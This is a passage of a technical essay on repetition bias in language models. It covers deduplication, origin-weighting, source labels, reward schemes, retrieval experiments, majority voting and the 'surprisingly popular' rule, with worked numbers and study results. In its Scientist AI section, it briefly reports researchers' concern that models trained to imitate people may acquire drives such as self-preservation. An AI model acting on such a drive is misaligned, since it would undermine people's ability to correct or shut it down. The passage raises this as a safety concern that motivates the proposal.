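Using different models may help more than changing how copies of the same model are connected. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had small groups of models discuss tasks that included estimating quantities in images, reviewing papers and forecasting sports results. Discussion helped groups that mixed models from different families, but not groups of copies of one model.

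## Training methods that weigh evidence instead of mentions

Mixing models from different developers does little good if they all learned the same mistake from the same web pages. Developers can also try to keep a model from learning the mistake by changing what it trains on, how much each document counts and which answers they reward.

### Counting origins instead of documents

Developers usually remove copies before training. In the earlier example of a hundred documents, ninety repeat one study that supports the majority answer, and ten report four independent studies that support a rival. Suppose sixty of the ninety are identical copies of a press release. Keeping only one copy leaves 31 documents for the majority answer and lowers its share from 90% to 76%. The other thirty describe the study in their own words, so a filter that compares wording won't remove them.

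A stricter method groups documents by the study they rely on and lets each study count once. If document $d$ belongs to a group of $n_d$ documents and the model's loss on it is $\ell_d$, training minimises

$$L = \sum_d \frac{\ell_d}{n_d}$$

This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the weighted shares of the answers. The ninety documents now have a total weight of 1, and the ten have a total weight of 4.

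| Treatment of the hundred documents | Weight for the majority answer | Weight for the rival | Probability of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Remove identical copies | 31 | 10 | 24% |
| Group by origin | 1 | 4 | 80% |

By Bayes' rule, the rival should get 96% if each study favours its own answer by 3 to 1. Training gives it only 80%, because the model learns to match each answer's share of the studies, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies the strength of independent pieces of evidence. If each study favoured its answer by only 1.1 to 1, the rival should get about 57%, but the model would still give it 80%. Grouping leads the model to favour the better-supported answer here, but it gives the model no information about how strong each study is.

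Finding where claims originated is the hard part. Sender and colleagues traced the old count of gut bacteria to one sentence published in 1972 by following citations by hand. Software could follow citations too, and it could look for shared mistakes, since two texts with the same mistake probably have a common source. But many web pages cite nothing, and a round figure such as "ten to one" has few distinctive details that could link it to a source.

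Somebody must also decide what counts as a separate origin. The fourteen studies behind the revised bacterial count all measured stool, so they count as fourteen origins if grouped by study but only one if grouped by method. Grouping by method would give the revised count the same weight as the guess it replaced.

Reducing the weight of ninety documents to that of one has another drawback. Models recall a fact much better when many documents mention it, so a model might fail to recall either answer. A developer could instead leave the ninety at full weight and raise the ten to a total of 360, which keeps the ratio at 4 to 1 in favour of the ten. Each of the ten would then count 36 times on average, and the model might memorise their wording without learning to use the claim. Training on several rewordings of each document would probably help.

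Most published figures on duplicates measure their volume. For example, removing copies cut Olmo 3's web collection by about three-quarters, but that figure doesn't measure how the model's answers to disputed questions changed.

### Quality scores and neglected work

Quality scores also change how much each answer counts. Suppose a filter includes seven copies of each of the best pages and drops the worst, as in the Olmo 3 example. If the ninety majority documents consist of thirty polished explanations in the top band, thirty ordinary pages that count once, and thirty poor pages that the filter drops, the majority's weight becomes 240. If one of the rival's ten documents reaches the top band, four count once, and five are badly formatted preprints that the filter drops, the rival's weight becomes 11. Its share falls from 10% to about 4%, although nobody judged its evidence.

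The same filter could have helped the rival. If all ten of its documents had reached the top band, their weight would have been 70 and their share 23%. The outcome depends on whether good minority work resembles the writing that the classifier learned to score highly.

A score for evidence would measure whether a page explains how its author arrived at a claim, with measurements, methods and uncertainties. The sentence from 1972 and most of the pages that repeated it would get low scores, while the revised estimate would get a high one. The score would still be easy to game, because a fabricated study also has methods and tables, and a persistent crank may describe his procedure at great length.

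Developers could test a filter on old disputes by collecting minority hypotheses that later evidence confirmed and others that it refuted, then checking how much of the original writing on each the filter keeps. If it drops both groups equally, it is removing unpopular work. If it keeps more of the confirmed group, it has some ability to detect evidence, although famous old disputes may be easier to judge than current ones.

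### Labelling documents with their source

Developers can put a label with the publisher, date and type in front of a document instead of dropping it. The model then learns which claims tend to appear in each kind of source. Suppose the hundred documents are 85 web pages, 83 of which support the majority answer, and 15 journal articles, 7 of which do. The model would learn that web pages nearly always support that answer and journal articles support it about half the time.

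| Label | For the majority | For the rival | Rival's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 83 | 2 | 2% |
| Journal article | 7 | 8 | 53% |
| No label | 90 | 10 | 10% |

A model that learned these proportions would capture the disagreement between journals and web pages. But it would still be counting documents within each group, and something would have to make it answer as journals do. If a user's question carries no label, the model may average over all the groups and return to 10%.

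A document's date may be more useful than its publisher. In 2016, few documents gave the revised ratio of bacteria to human cells, but those that did were all recent. A model given the dates might learn that a later figure presented as a correction often replaces an earlier one.

There is little evidence that models use such labels as intended. In the experiments on implicit meta-learning, models learned more from definitions whose tag had proved reliable, but the effect was small and the tags were artificial. The 2025 work by Ravfogel and colleagues gives an indirect reason to expect some benefit. Their small model learned to separate truthful texts from untruthful ones only long after it had memorised the facts, and a correct label would have given it that distinction from the start. But if developers label sources as reliable because they agree with the rest of the corpus, the labels only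 reflect the majority's opinion. Developers could avoid this by basing labels on how accurate a source's claims proved when somebody later checked them.

### Scientist AI: recording that someone made a claim

A more radical proposal changes what a document counts as evidence for. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system they call Scientist AI. Their main aim is safety. They worry that models trained to imitate people will pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, so they want a predictor that estimates what is true and has no stake in the result. Their proposed method of preparing its training data also bears on repetition.

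An ordinary model is trained to reproduce the sentence "Bacteria outnumber human cells ten to one." Scientist AI would instead store a record of who made the claim, in which publication and on what date, so the record is true even if the claim is false. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act.

One training method reserves a separate "factual syntax" for direct measurements, program outputs, proven statements and hypotheses. A hypothesis written in this form is a latent variable, an unknown that the system has to infer. Whenever a record states that an author wrote $x$, the system must include "$x$ is true" among the possible explanations for why the author wrote it. For example, people might write that a museum closes on Mondays because it does, because they copied an old guidebook, or because they want to keep visitors away.

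Two components do the inference. An Explainer proposes statements that might account for the records, and a Predictor assigns probabilities to them. The target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability of each statement given a starting probability and all the data. For competing theories $T_1$ and $T_2$ and directly observed data $D$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(T_1 \mid D)}{P(T_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(T_1)}{P(T_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid T_1)}{P(D \mid T_2)}$$

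The formula does not include the number of scientists who accept each theory. Their agreement is one more thing to explain, and the system can treat the current consensus as a hypothesis instead of a fact. A theory with few supporters would rank above a popular one if it made the observations sufficiently more probable.

Changing the records does not by itself stop repetition from counting. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be records that $n$ documents assert $x$, and let $z$ stand for a possible history of who copied whom. Then

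$$P(x \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) \propto P(x) \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid x, z)$$

Suppose ninety records give the same figure. If the system considers only the history in which every writer checked the claim separately, it counts the records as ninety pieces of evidence, and the majority answer wins by far too large a margin. If it also considers the history in which all ninety writers relied on one study, and finds that this better explains their identical figures, it counts them roughly once. The design forces the system to consider whether $x$ is true, but the system considers the copying history only if the Explainer proposes it, so a poor Explainer could leave repetition bias in place.

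Bengio and colleagues specify requirements for this conversion of text but give no completed algorithm. A working program would have to separate assertions from quotation, irony and preference across billions of pages, and decide whether a table in a paper is an observation or a claim. Their accuracy results also assume ever more data and computation. They say the premise that facts will usually explain many records better than other causes do still needs empirical validation.

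### Can testimony be enough?

People wrote almost everything a language model trains on. Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a system trained mostly on communication acts may never learn to use factual syntax properly in history, medicine or politics, where it would rarely see an observed fact. They reply that the compulsory variable "$x$ is true" gives the system practice with factual syntax in every field, and that its data will include medical observations, replicated measurements and verified proofs.

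That reply deals with practice, but testimony also has a problem of identification. Suppose $k$ of $n$ independent sources assert $x$ and the rest deny it. If $x$ is true and each source is right with probability $p$, this pattern has the probability

$$\binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The formula is the same if $x$ is false and each source is right with probability $1-p$. A large majority could therefore mean that the sources are good and the claim is true, or that the sources are bad and the claim is false, and we can't tell which from the records alone.

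People can judge a source's reliability by checking some of its claims themselves, and a system could do the same with proofs, computations and instrument readings. If a source was right about nine of ten claims that the system could check, and every level of reliability seemed equally likely beforehand, the source's estimated reliability is (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 83%. Its answer to another yes-or-no question then supports that answer at odds of 5 to 1. This works only to the extent that the source is similarly reliable on claims the system can't check. A chemist who reports boiling points accurately may still be wrong about the causes of a disease.

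Even a measurement usually reaches the system through somebody's report. Eddy Palmer's 1954 study of stomach linings used a stain that showed the relevant bacteria poorly. A system that stored "these stomachs contained no bacteria" as an observation would build the mistake into its evidence. Storing "Palmer reported seeing no bacteria with this stain" would avoid this and leave open the possibility that bacteria cause ulcers. The second record is safer but much weaker, and a system that always chose this kind of record would have almost no observations on which to base its estimates of reliability.

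The objection doesn't refute the proposal, since scientists also learn most of what they know from others, but it does limit what we can expect from it. Where nobody can check any of the relevant sources, the system should give an uncertain answer. Bengio and colleagues allow for this. Their predictor may be honest and still wrong, and the software around it can withhold a prediction.

### What post-training rewards

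Suppose a conventional model starts post-training with a credence of 0.7 in answer A. If it gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise, its best policy is to answer A every time and never mention an alternative.

Developers can instead ask for a probability $q$ and apply a penalty called the Brier score, the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome (1 if A is true and 0 if it is false). When A has a probability $p$ of being true, the expected penalty is

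$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

Suppose a model has credence $p$ that claim A is true rather than a rival claim B, and it reports a probability of $q$ for A. Under the Brier score, its expected penalty is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$. The slope of this penalty with respect to $q$ is $2(q-p)$, so the penalty is smallest when $q = p$. With a credence of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 if the model reports 0.7 and 0.30 if it reports certainty. Training on this score therefore rewards the model for assigning B a probability of 30%.

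The difficulty is that each prediction has to be scored against a known outcome. A forecast of next month's rain can be checked against the weather, but an estimate of the ratio of bacteria to human cells has to be checked against an answer key, and a key written in 2015 would have listed ten to one. A model that correctly doubted this figure and gave it a probability of 0.3 would have received a penalty of 0.49, while a model that repeated the error with full confidence would have received no penalty. Training would therefore have calibrated the model to the answer key, including its errors.

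Old scientific disputes offer a partial solution to this problem. A developer could train a model on text up to some year, ask it to assign probabilities to hypotheses that were then in dispute, and score those probabilities against the results of later experiments. The choice of disputes matters a great deal because histories of science cover dissenters who turned out to be right far more than the many who were wrong. If half the unpopular hypotheses in the training set were correct, but only one in twenty were correct in general, the model would learn to overrate them.

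In mathematics and programming, developers can reward a model for answers that pass an automatic check. A valid proof passes even if nobody expected the theorem to be true, so a claim's popularity doesn't directly affect the reward. But the check covers only what somebody has specified, so a program can pass all its tests and still fail in use. Other questions, such as whether stress contributes to ulcers, have no comparable check.

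Rewards based on approval are the most likely to bring the majority view back. Developers commonly reward answers that raters like while penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of that penalty, the best new probabilities are

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

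Suppose grouping by origin has raised the probability of the rival answer to 80%, but 90% of raters approve of the majority answer and only 10% of the rival. If those shares are the rewards and $\beta = 0.4$, training multiplies the majority's odds by $e^{(0.9-0.1)/0.4}$, or about 7.4. The rival then falls from 80% to 35%, which undoes the work on the corpus.

Raters improve answers when their beliefs are more accurate than the average web page, which may be why chat models do so well on questions about common misconceptions. Raters could also help with disputed claims if developers showed them the evidence and asked how well it supported the answer. A rater who saw four studies supporting an answer and one against it might approve the answer even if she had never heard it before. Rating answers this way costs more than asking whether they seem right, and it requires raters who can read the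 studies.

### A conjecture that most experts believed

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made eighty years earlier. Mathematicians had strongly expected the conjecture to be true, so the case is a useful test of whether a model can reason to a conclusion that contradicts a common belief.

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among $n$ points in a plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős arranged points in a square grid and got a number of pairs that grows as $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ for some constant $c$. This is only slightly faster than $n$, because the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount, but the model found arrangements that do.

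Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, present a shorter proof that they checked themselves, along with each mathematician's reflections. Their proof gives an exponent about $6 \times 10^{-38}$ above 1, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, reports that Will Sawin has since raised the exponent to about 1.014. The best proven upper bound on the exponent is still 4/3, so the true growth rate is unknown.

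Nobody seems to have polled mathematicians beforehand, but their recollections agree. The joint introduction states that "perhaps most experts" believed the conjecture. Noga Alon says this was the common belief and thinks everyone working in combinatorial geometry had considered the problem. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

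Gowers also explains that he was confident because Erdős's conjecture implies a related one about how many different distances must occur among $n$ points. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had proved a result very close to that second conjecture, so he expected a proof of the first to follow eventually. Their result gave Erdős's conjecture some support, but much less than a proof would have, because a false statement can have true consequences.

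Eighty years without a counterexample was also weaker evidence for the conjecture than it looked, because few people may have spent long looking for one. Thomas Bloom thinks most people had put their effort into proving the conjecture, partly because Erdős consistently said he believed it. However, Erdős offered $500 for a proof or a disproof, and Jacob Tsimerman briefly tried to build a counterexample but made no progress. The bacterial theory of ulcers had the same problem, since a reader could not tell whether it had been refuted or neglected.

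The right approach looked unpromising for a mathematical reason. Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a + bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. The natural generalisation is to pick another number system of this kind and take more and more points from it. Sawin explains that this only reproduces Erdős's bound, whichever system one picks, which gives no reason to try a sequence of systems. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed, used increasingly complex number systems, and mapped the resulting points onto the plane. Tsimerman had thought of increasing the complexity but considered it daunting and unlikely to work.

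According to Arul Shankar, a significant majority of the thoughts in the model's written reasoning were attempts to construct a counterexample. He suggests that it had some mixture of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a tendency to attempt constructions. The model could have had all of these without believing that the conjecture was false. It may have pursued an answer it gave a low probability, as the doctors in the earlier example should have done with the neglected treatment.

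Gowers illustrates the value of choosing to look for a counterexample by imagining the hints an expert would have needed. To an expert who gives the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, the hint "Look for a counterexample" is worth $\log_2(1/0.05)$, or about 4.3 bits, because it points her where she would not have looked. It would be worth only one bit if she thought the conjecture equally likely to be true or false.

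Melanie Matchett Wood warns against concluding too much from the result. She believes that a group with the same expertise would have found a counterexample in a similar amount of time, but that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. She also points out that a single success leaves out the times an AI claimed to have a proof and was wrong. Alon and colleagues discuss the proof but not the model's training, so their account can't show which rewards led the model to contradict the experts.

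*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a second system that later took much the same route, a team of AI agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the team carried forward partial results, objections and failed attempts, and it independently arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution. This makes pure luck a less likely explanation, although the researchers chose the problem after learning that a counterexample existed.

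In mathematics, a correct minority can persuade others unusually easily. The argument fits in a few pages, and even a reader who trusts Erdős's judgement can check each step. A model that rejected the common view of a disease would need patient data to persuade people, and collecting it could take years.

### What developers' written rules require

Some developers also publish the principles they want their models to follow, and use them in training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company's model, Claude, should base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this puts it in tension with official scientific or government bodies. Claude should also convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

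Under this rule, Claude should favour a minority hypothesis when the evidence supports it, but not merely because it is a minority view. An official position can be evidence, because the body behind it may have reviewed many studies. Claude should give that review appropriate weight but still report a different conclusion if better evidence supports it. The constitution sets a different default for contested political topics such as abortion, where Claude may explain the arguments but should normally keep its own opinion to itself.

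OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a reorganisation around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises another, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Human agency, also among the five, includes strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

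| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec, as summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Match confidence to evidence and reasoning | Be truthful about what the model is uncertain about |
| Official consensus | Evidence may justify departing from it | The stated value of honesty gives no ranking |
| Minority views | Protected indirectly, where evidence supports them | Helped indirectly, where users need them to understand a question |

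An earlier revision of the Spec, in August 2026, was more relevant to the problem of popular errors. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* state that it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "Why do bacteria outnumber human cells ten to one?" contains such a premise, but a model can correct it only if it recognises that the premise is false.

The same gap affects both companies' rules. A model that learned the old ratio from thousands of documents could repeat it sincerely. It might also sincerely report that the evidence was strong, because it had taken the number of documents for evidence. A rule against deception doesn't correct this, and a rule about evidence does so only if earlier training has taught the model to recognise when documents copy one another.

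Neither company claims that its models follow the rules perfectly. The introduction to the online edition of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its ideals. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, says that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully meet the new Spec and that the company is exploring new training methods.

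The examples in a rulebook may matter as much as its principles. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in philosophy to the old one but complains that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. An example about a flat Earth would have this fault because popularity, expert opinion and evidence all favour the same answer. The bacterial ratio in 2016 would teach more because popularity and evidence favoured different answers at the time.

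## Repeated documents, majority votes and instructions when the model is used

Developers can give a finished model new evidence without changing its weights. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant pages and copies passages from them into the prompt alongside the user's question, and the model answers from those passages. A model trained on text from 2015 could have given the revised ratio of bacteria to human cells in 2016 if the search had found the right paper. But most pages about the ratio still gave ten to one, so the prompt could easily have had the same imbalance as the training corpus.

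### Government agencies, social media users and repeated tables

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 open-weight models, with 3 billion to 72 billion weights, choose between documents that contradict each other. The facts were about invented people, companies and places, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. Each prompt contained two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and asked for that detail. Each of the 7,440 pairs appeared in both orders because models often favour a particular position.

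The sources were also invented, and included government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users. Schuster and colleagues measured how much adding the sources changed the probability of an answer. If a model gave answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 60% when A came from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency was 10 percentage points.

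All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one without. Eleven favoured government agencies and newspapers over both kinds of individual, and government agencies ranked first overall. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. Most models rarely chose "Can't be answered" when it was offered, although the prompt seldom gave them a good reason to choose either answer.

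The next test set a government agency against social media users whose claim had more support or appeared more often.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with two copies of the table | 30.0 points |
| Two users, named together over one copy | 6.2 points |

Every model switched to the social media claim when there were two copies of the table, but kept to the government's version when there was one copy, even though two users disagreed with it. A reader who cared about evidence would treat the first and third cases alike, since both have two users making the same claim, and would give no weight to a second copy from a single user. The models did nearly the opposite. This is a clear case of repetition bias, which means favouring a claim because its text occurs more than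 once, whether or not a new source supports it.

### Reducing repetition bias

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore repetition. Schuster and colleagues added an instruction to identify the sources for each answer and assess their credibility, ending with "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This moved the models back towards their original preferences, but in most cases not far enough to restore the original ranking of sources. The effect was larger when one user's claim was repeated than when two users agreed.

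Further training did better. The team made a copy of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, and trained the copy to answer a prompt with a repeated table as the original model answered the same prompt without the repetition. If $f_t$ is the original model, $f_s$ the copy, $U$ a prompt without repetition and $R$ the same prompt with a table repeated, the training minimised

$$L = 0.2\,D\bigl(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(U)\bigr) + 0.8\,D\bigl(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(R)\bigr)$$

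Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term keeps the copy's ordinary answers close to the original's, and the second penalises the copy for changing an answer because of repetition.

The training used only newspapers and named individuals as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users. The training and an instruction to consider credibility together cut the effect of repetition by 79%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, when a government agency opposed an unattributed claim. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. When the agency opposed a social media user, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

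The method removes the effect of repetition but keeps the model's ranking of sources, justified or not. A careful social media post correcting a government agency's mistake would still start at a disadvantage. Schuster and colleagues say that no ranking is right in every context, and that individuals can be more credible than institutions on some subjects.

It's also unclear how well the results apply to ordinary use. The repeated tables were identical, so a simple program could have removed the copies, whereas repeated content on real web pages usually has different wording. The models had to choose an answer immediately, without step-by-step reasoning, and a model that can reason first may detect that two tables are the same.

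### Which evidence changes a model's answer

Rewording doesn't seem to remove the problem. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 15,058 real documents on 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. One experiment gave models only documents that opposed their initial answer, either different documents or paraphrases of a single one.

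| Model | Changed its answer after different documents | Changed its answer after paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |

The paraphrases added no evidence, yet they changed more answers than different documents did. When different documents did change an answer, it took fewer of them, an average of 1.3 for Llama compared with 1.7 paraphrases. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the averages cover only the questions on which a model changed its answer. If paraphrases also changed answers that were harder to change, that alone would raise their average.

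Documents near the start of the prompt had more influence than later ones. Models also couldn't reliably identify what had influenced them. Naphade asked Llama which document mattered most to its answer, then removed the documents one at a time to check. Llama was right on 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing, since each question had about nine documents.

The quality of a document's argument may influence models less than a reader would hope. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) found that models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored whether it contained scientific references or had a neutral tone. This seems to conflict with the preference for government agencies, but a label naming the source is much easier to use than signs of care within the text. Relying on relevance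 hurts a minority hypothesis whose main advantage is better evidence, because a page that repeats the question's wording and asserts an answer could outweigh one that reports measurements.

Reasoning helps models weigh numerical evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), models saw the results of repeated tosses, either as a full record or as a summary. When they answered directly, they gave a full record of 64 observations the weight of 17 to 30 observations, and a summary of the same 64 the weight of anywhere from 16 to 107. After reasoning, they gave both the weight of 58 to 67. When they saw a rate without the number of observations behind it, they gave it the weight of only 3 to 9.

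Naphade, by contrast, found that asking for step-by-step reasoning changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. An average can hide changes in opposite directions, but the difference between the two experiments also makes sense because a model can count 64 tosses, whereas a paragraph about caffeine and memory doesn't state how much evidence it contains or whether another paragraph came from the same study.

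### Familiar claims and minority opinions

People tend to rate a statement as more true if they have seen it before, even when given no reason to believe it, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants run on GPT-3. Seeing a statement earlier raised ratings of its truth, but not of its importance, interest or cheerfulness.

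Newer models don't all behave this way. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four models play a social media user. Each model read five feeds of four posts each, with one statement repeated in every feed, and then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7.

- Gemma 3 4B rated repeated statements as more true, which resembles the effect in people.
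- Qwen2.5 7B gave them higher ratings of every kind, so familiarity seems to have raised its ratings in general.
- Llama 3.1 8B rated them as slightly more true but lowered some of its other ratings.
- GPT-5-nano showed no effect on truth and was mildly sceptical of repeated content.

GPT-5-nano's result shows that repetition bias isn't inevitable, but not that the model would resist repetition in a set of search results. The model only had to rate the repeated post, and there was no competing claim. In the experiment with conflicting tables, the models had to choose between two claims and had almost no information other than repetition to help them decide.

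Summaries can also underrepresent minority opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two subjects, tariffs and how AI had changed their lives, and had 18 models summarise them. It then scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary captured each person's opinion. Every model's summaries scored lower for people who thought they disagreed with most Americans, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

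When a program picked out unusual opinions by their content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the difference in group size alone doesn't explain the gaps. The scores are rough because they come from a small model whose ratings correlated with people's at about 0.48.

A fair summary of opinions should still report how many people hold each one. If 900 participants oppose a tariff and 100 support it, a reader needs both numbers as well as the minority's reasons. A summary of evidence should treat such counts differently, because a hundred opinions that rest on one study add little to that study. So a model that has learned to summarise opinions well may still summarise evidence badly.

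### Voting over a model's own answers

A developer can ask a model the same question many times and keep the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. The responses differ because the program picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering may reason differently each time.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and six different wrong answers 10% of the time each. A single sample is more likely to be wrong than right. But if $p_1$ is the probability of the correct answer, $p_k$ the probability of each of the others and $N$ the number of samples, a theorem in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) guarantees that the vote is right with a probability of at least

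$$1 - \sum_{k \geq 2} e^{-N(\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_k})^2}$$

In this example, $(\sqrt{0.4} - \sqrt{0.1})^2$ is 0.1, so with 101 samples the formula gives $1 - 6e^{-10.1}$, or more than 99.9%. The correct answer wins without a majority because the other votes are split among several wrong answers.

Suppose the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority vote among 101 samples will nearly always be wrong, as it would be among judges who are each worse than chance. Voting selects the model's most probable answer, and more samples only make that answer more certain to win. If a model's answer is "ten to one" in 90% of samples because that ratio was common in its training text, a vote will discard the other 10%.

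Agreement among samples is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On difficult science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was right in 52% of those. The most common answer was right in 48% of all cases, so a user learned very little from knowing that the samples agreed.

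The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave less consistent answers across repeated samples and was slightly more accurate. Asking it to reason step by step raised the accuracy of its samples by about seven percentage points, and the error rate among its high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%. These models are older than today's best, but Ding found signs of the same overconfidence in a smaller check on three Claude models.

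Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found no consistent gain from voting on yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert subjects and future events. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. Weighting votes by the model's stated confidence didn't reliably help either. The tests had only 100 questions on each of three topics and 35 on the fourth, so the study could have missed moderate gains.

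Repeated sampling is much more useful when something outside the model can check the answers. If a correct proof appears in 2% of samples, a set of 100 samples will include it about 87% of the time, since $1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$. A proof checker can pick it out, although a vote would almost never choose it. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) proposes training a model to compare and combine the candidate solutions instead of counting them.

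Voting across different models can fail when the models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, especially if both were generally accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote did not always select it.

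Agreement among models is more reliable on some kinds of question than others, however. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement among different models to choose between 12 answers from one generator. This beat voting over the generator's own samples on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points, and the paper attributes the gain to less correlated errors. Models may share fewer mistakes when working through a problem than when recalling a popular misconception, which would explain the difference.

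### The "surprisingly popular" rule

A vote does not use what people know about one another. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose that in 2016 somebody asks 100 biologists whether bacteria outnumber human cells by ten to one or the numbers are about equal. Seventy-five say "ten to one", and on average they expect 90% of their colleagues to agree. The other 25 have read the revised estimate. They say "about equal", but they know the old ratio is in every textbook and expect 80% to give it. The average prediction for "ten to one" is

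$$0.75 \times 90\% + 0.25 \times 80\% = 87.5\%$$

Only 75% gave the old ratio, fewer than predicted. "About equal" got 25% when people expected 12.5%, so the rule selects it. A majority vote would have selected the old ratio.

The rule works because people who know the correction usually know the mistake too, while people who have learned only the mistake don't expect many others to disagree. Prelec and colleagues explain this with two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would answer "yes" if "yes" were true, and 60% would if it were false. People who know these figures but not which world they live in will predict that between 60% and 90% of people answer "yes". When "yes" is false, the actual share is 60%, which is below the predictions, so the rule chooses "no" even though most people said "yes".

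In tests with people, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting over 490 questions. It cut errors by 48% on US state capitals, its best result, but by only 14% on general knowledge. For many of the general knowledge questions, people predicted a nearly even split, which gave the rule little information beyond the votes themselves. The economist Aurelien Baillon told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences in 2017 that if people can't judge what others think and guess 50/50, the rule gives the same result as a majority vote.

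The rule doesn't distinguish an informed minority from a deluded one. Suppose 98 people say the Earth is round and expect 99% to agree, while two say it is flat and expect 98% to say it is round. The average prediction for "round" is 98.98%, but only 98% say so, so the rule selects "flat". Prelec and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes people know how the vote would split if each answer were true. Here, most people slightly underestimate how many believe in a flat Earth. On questions that are almost settled, a small error like this is enough to reverse the result.

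### Why the rule does little for language models

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu used four models as voters on 871 questions about code review. The surprisingly popular rule and several related ones were each about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote, but they gave better estimates of how likely an answer was to be right, with calibration errors 21% to 32% lower. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) also found no advantage over a majority vote. It suggests that the majority is misled less often among models than in many studies of people, so the rule has fewer mistakes to correct.

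Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report that, on 35 expert questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. They write in their appendix that choosing the surprisingly popular answer produced large gains on the same questions, but the accuracies they list for individual models are between 8% and 29%, which fits the 80% figure. On the other benchmarks, the opposite answer did no better than chance, so the surprisingly popular rule is no use to someone who doesn't already know the answers.

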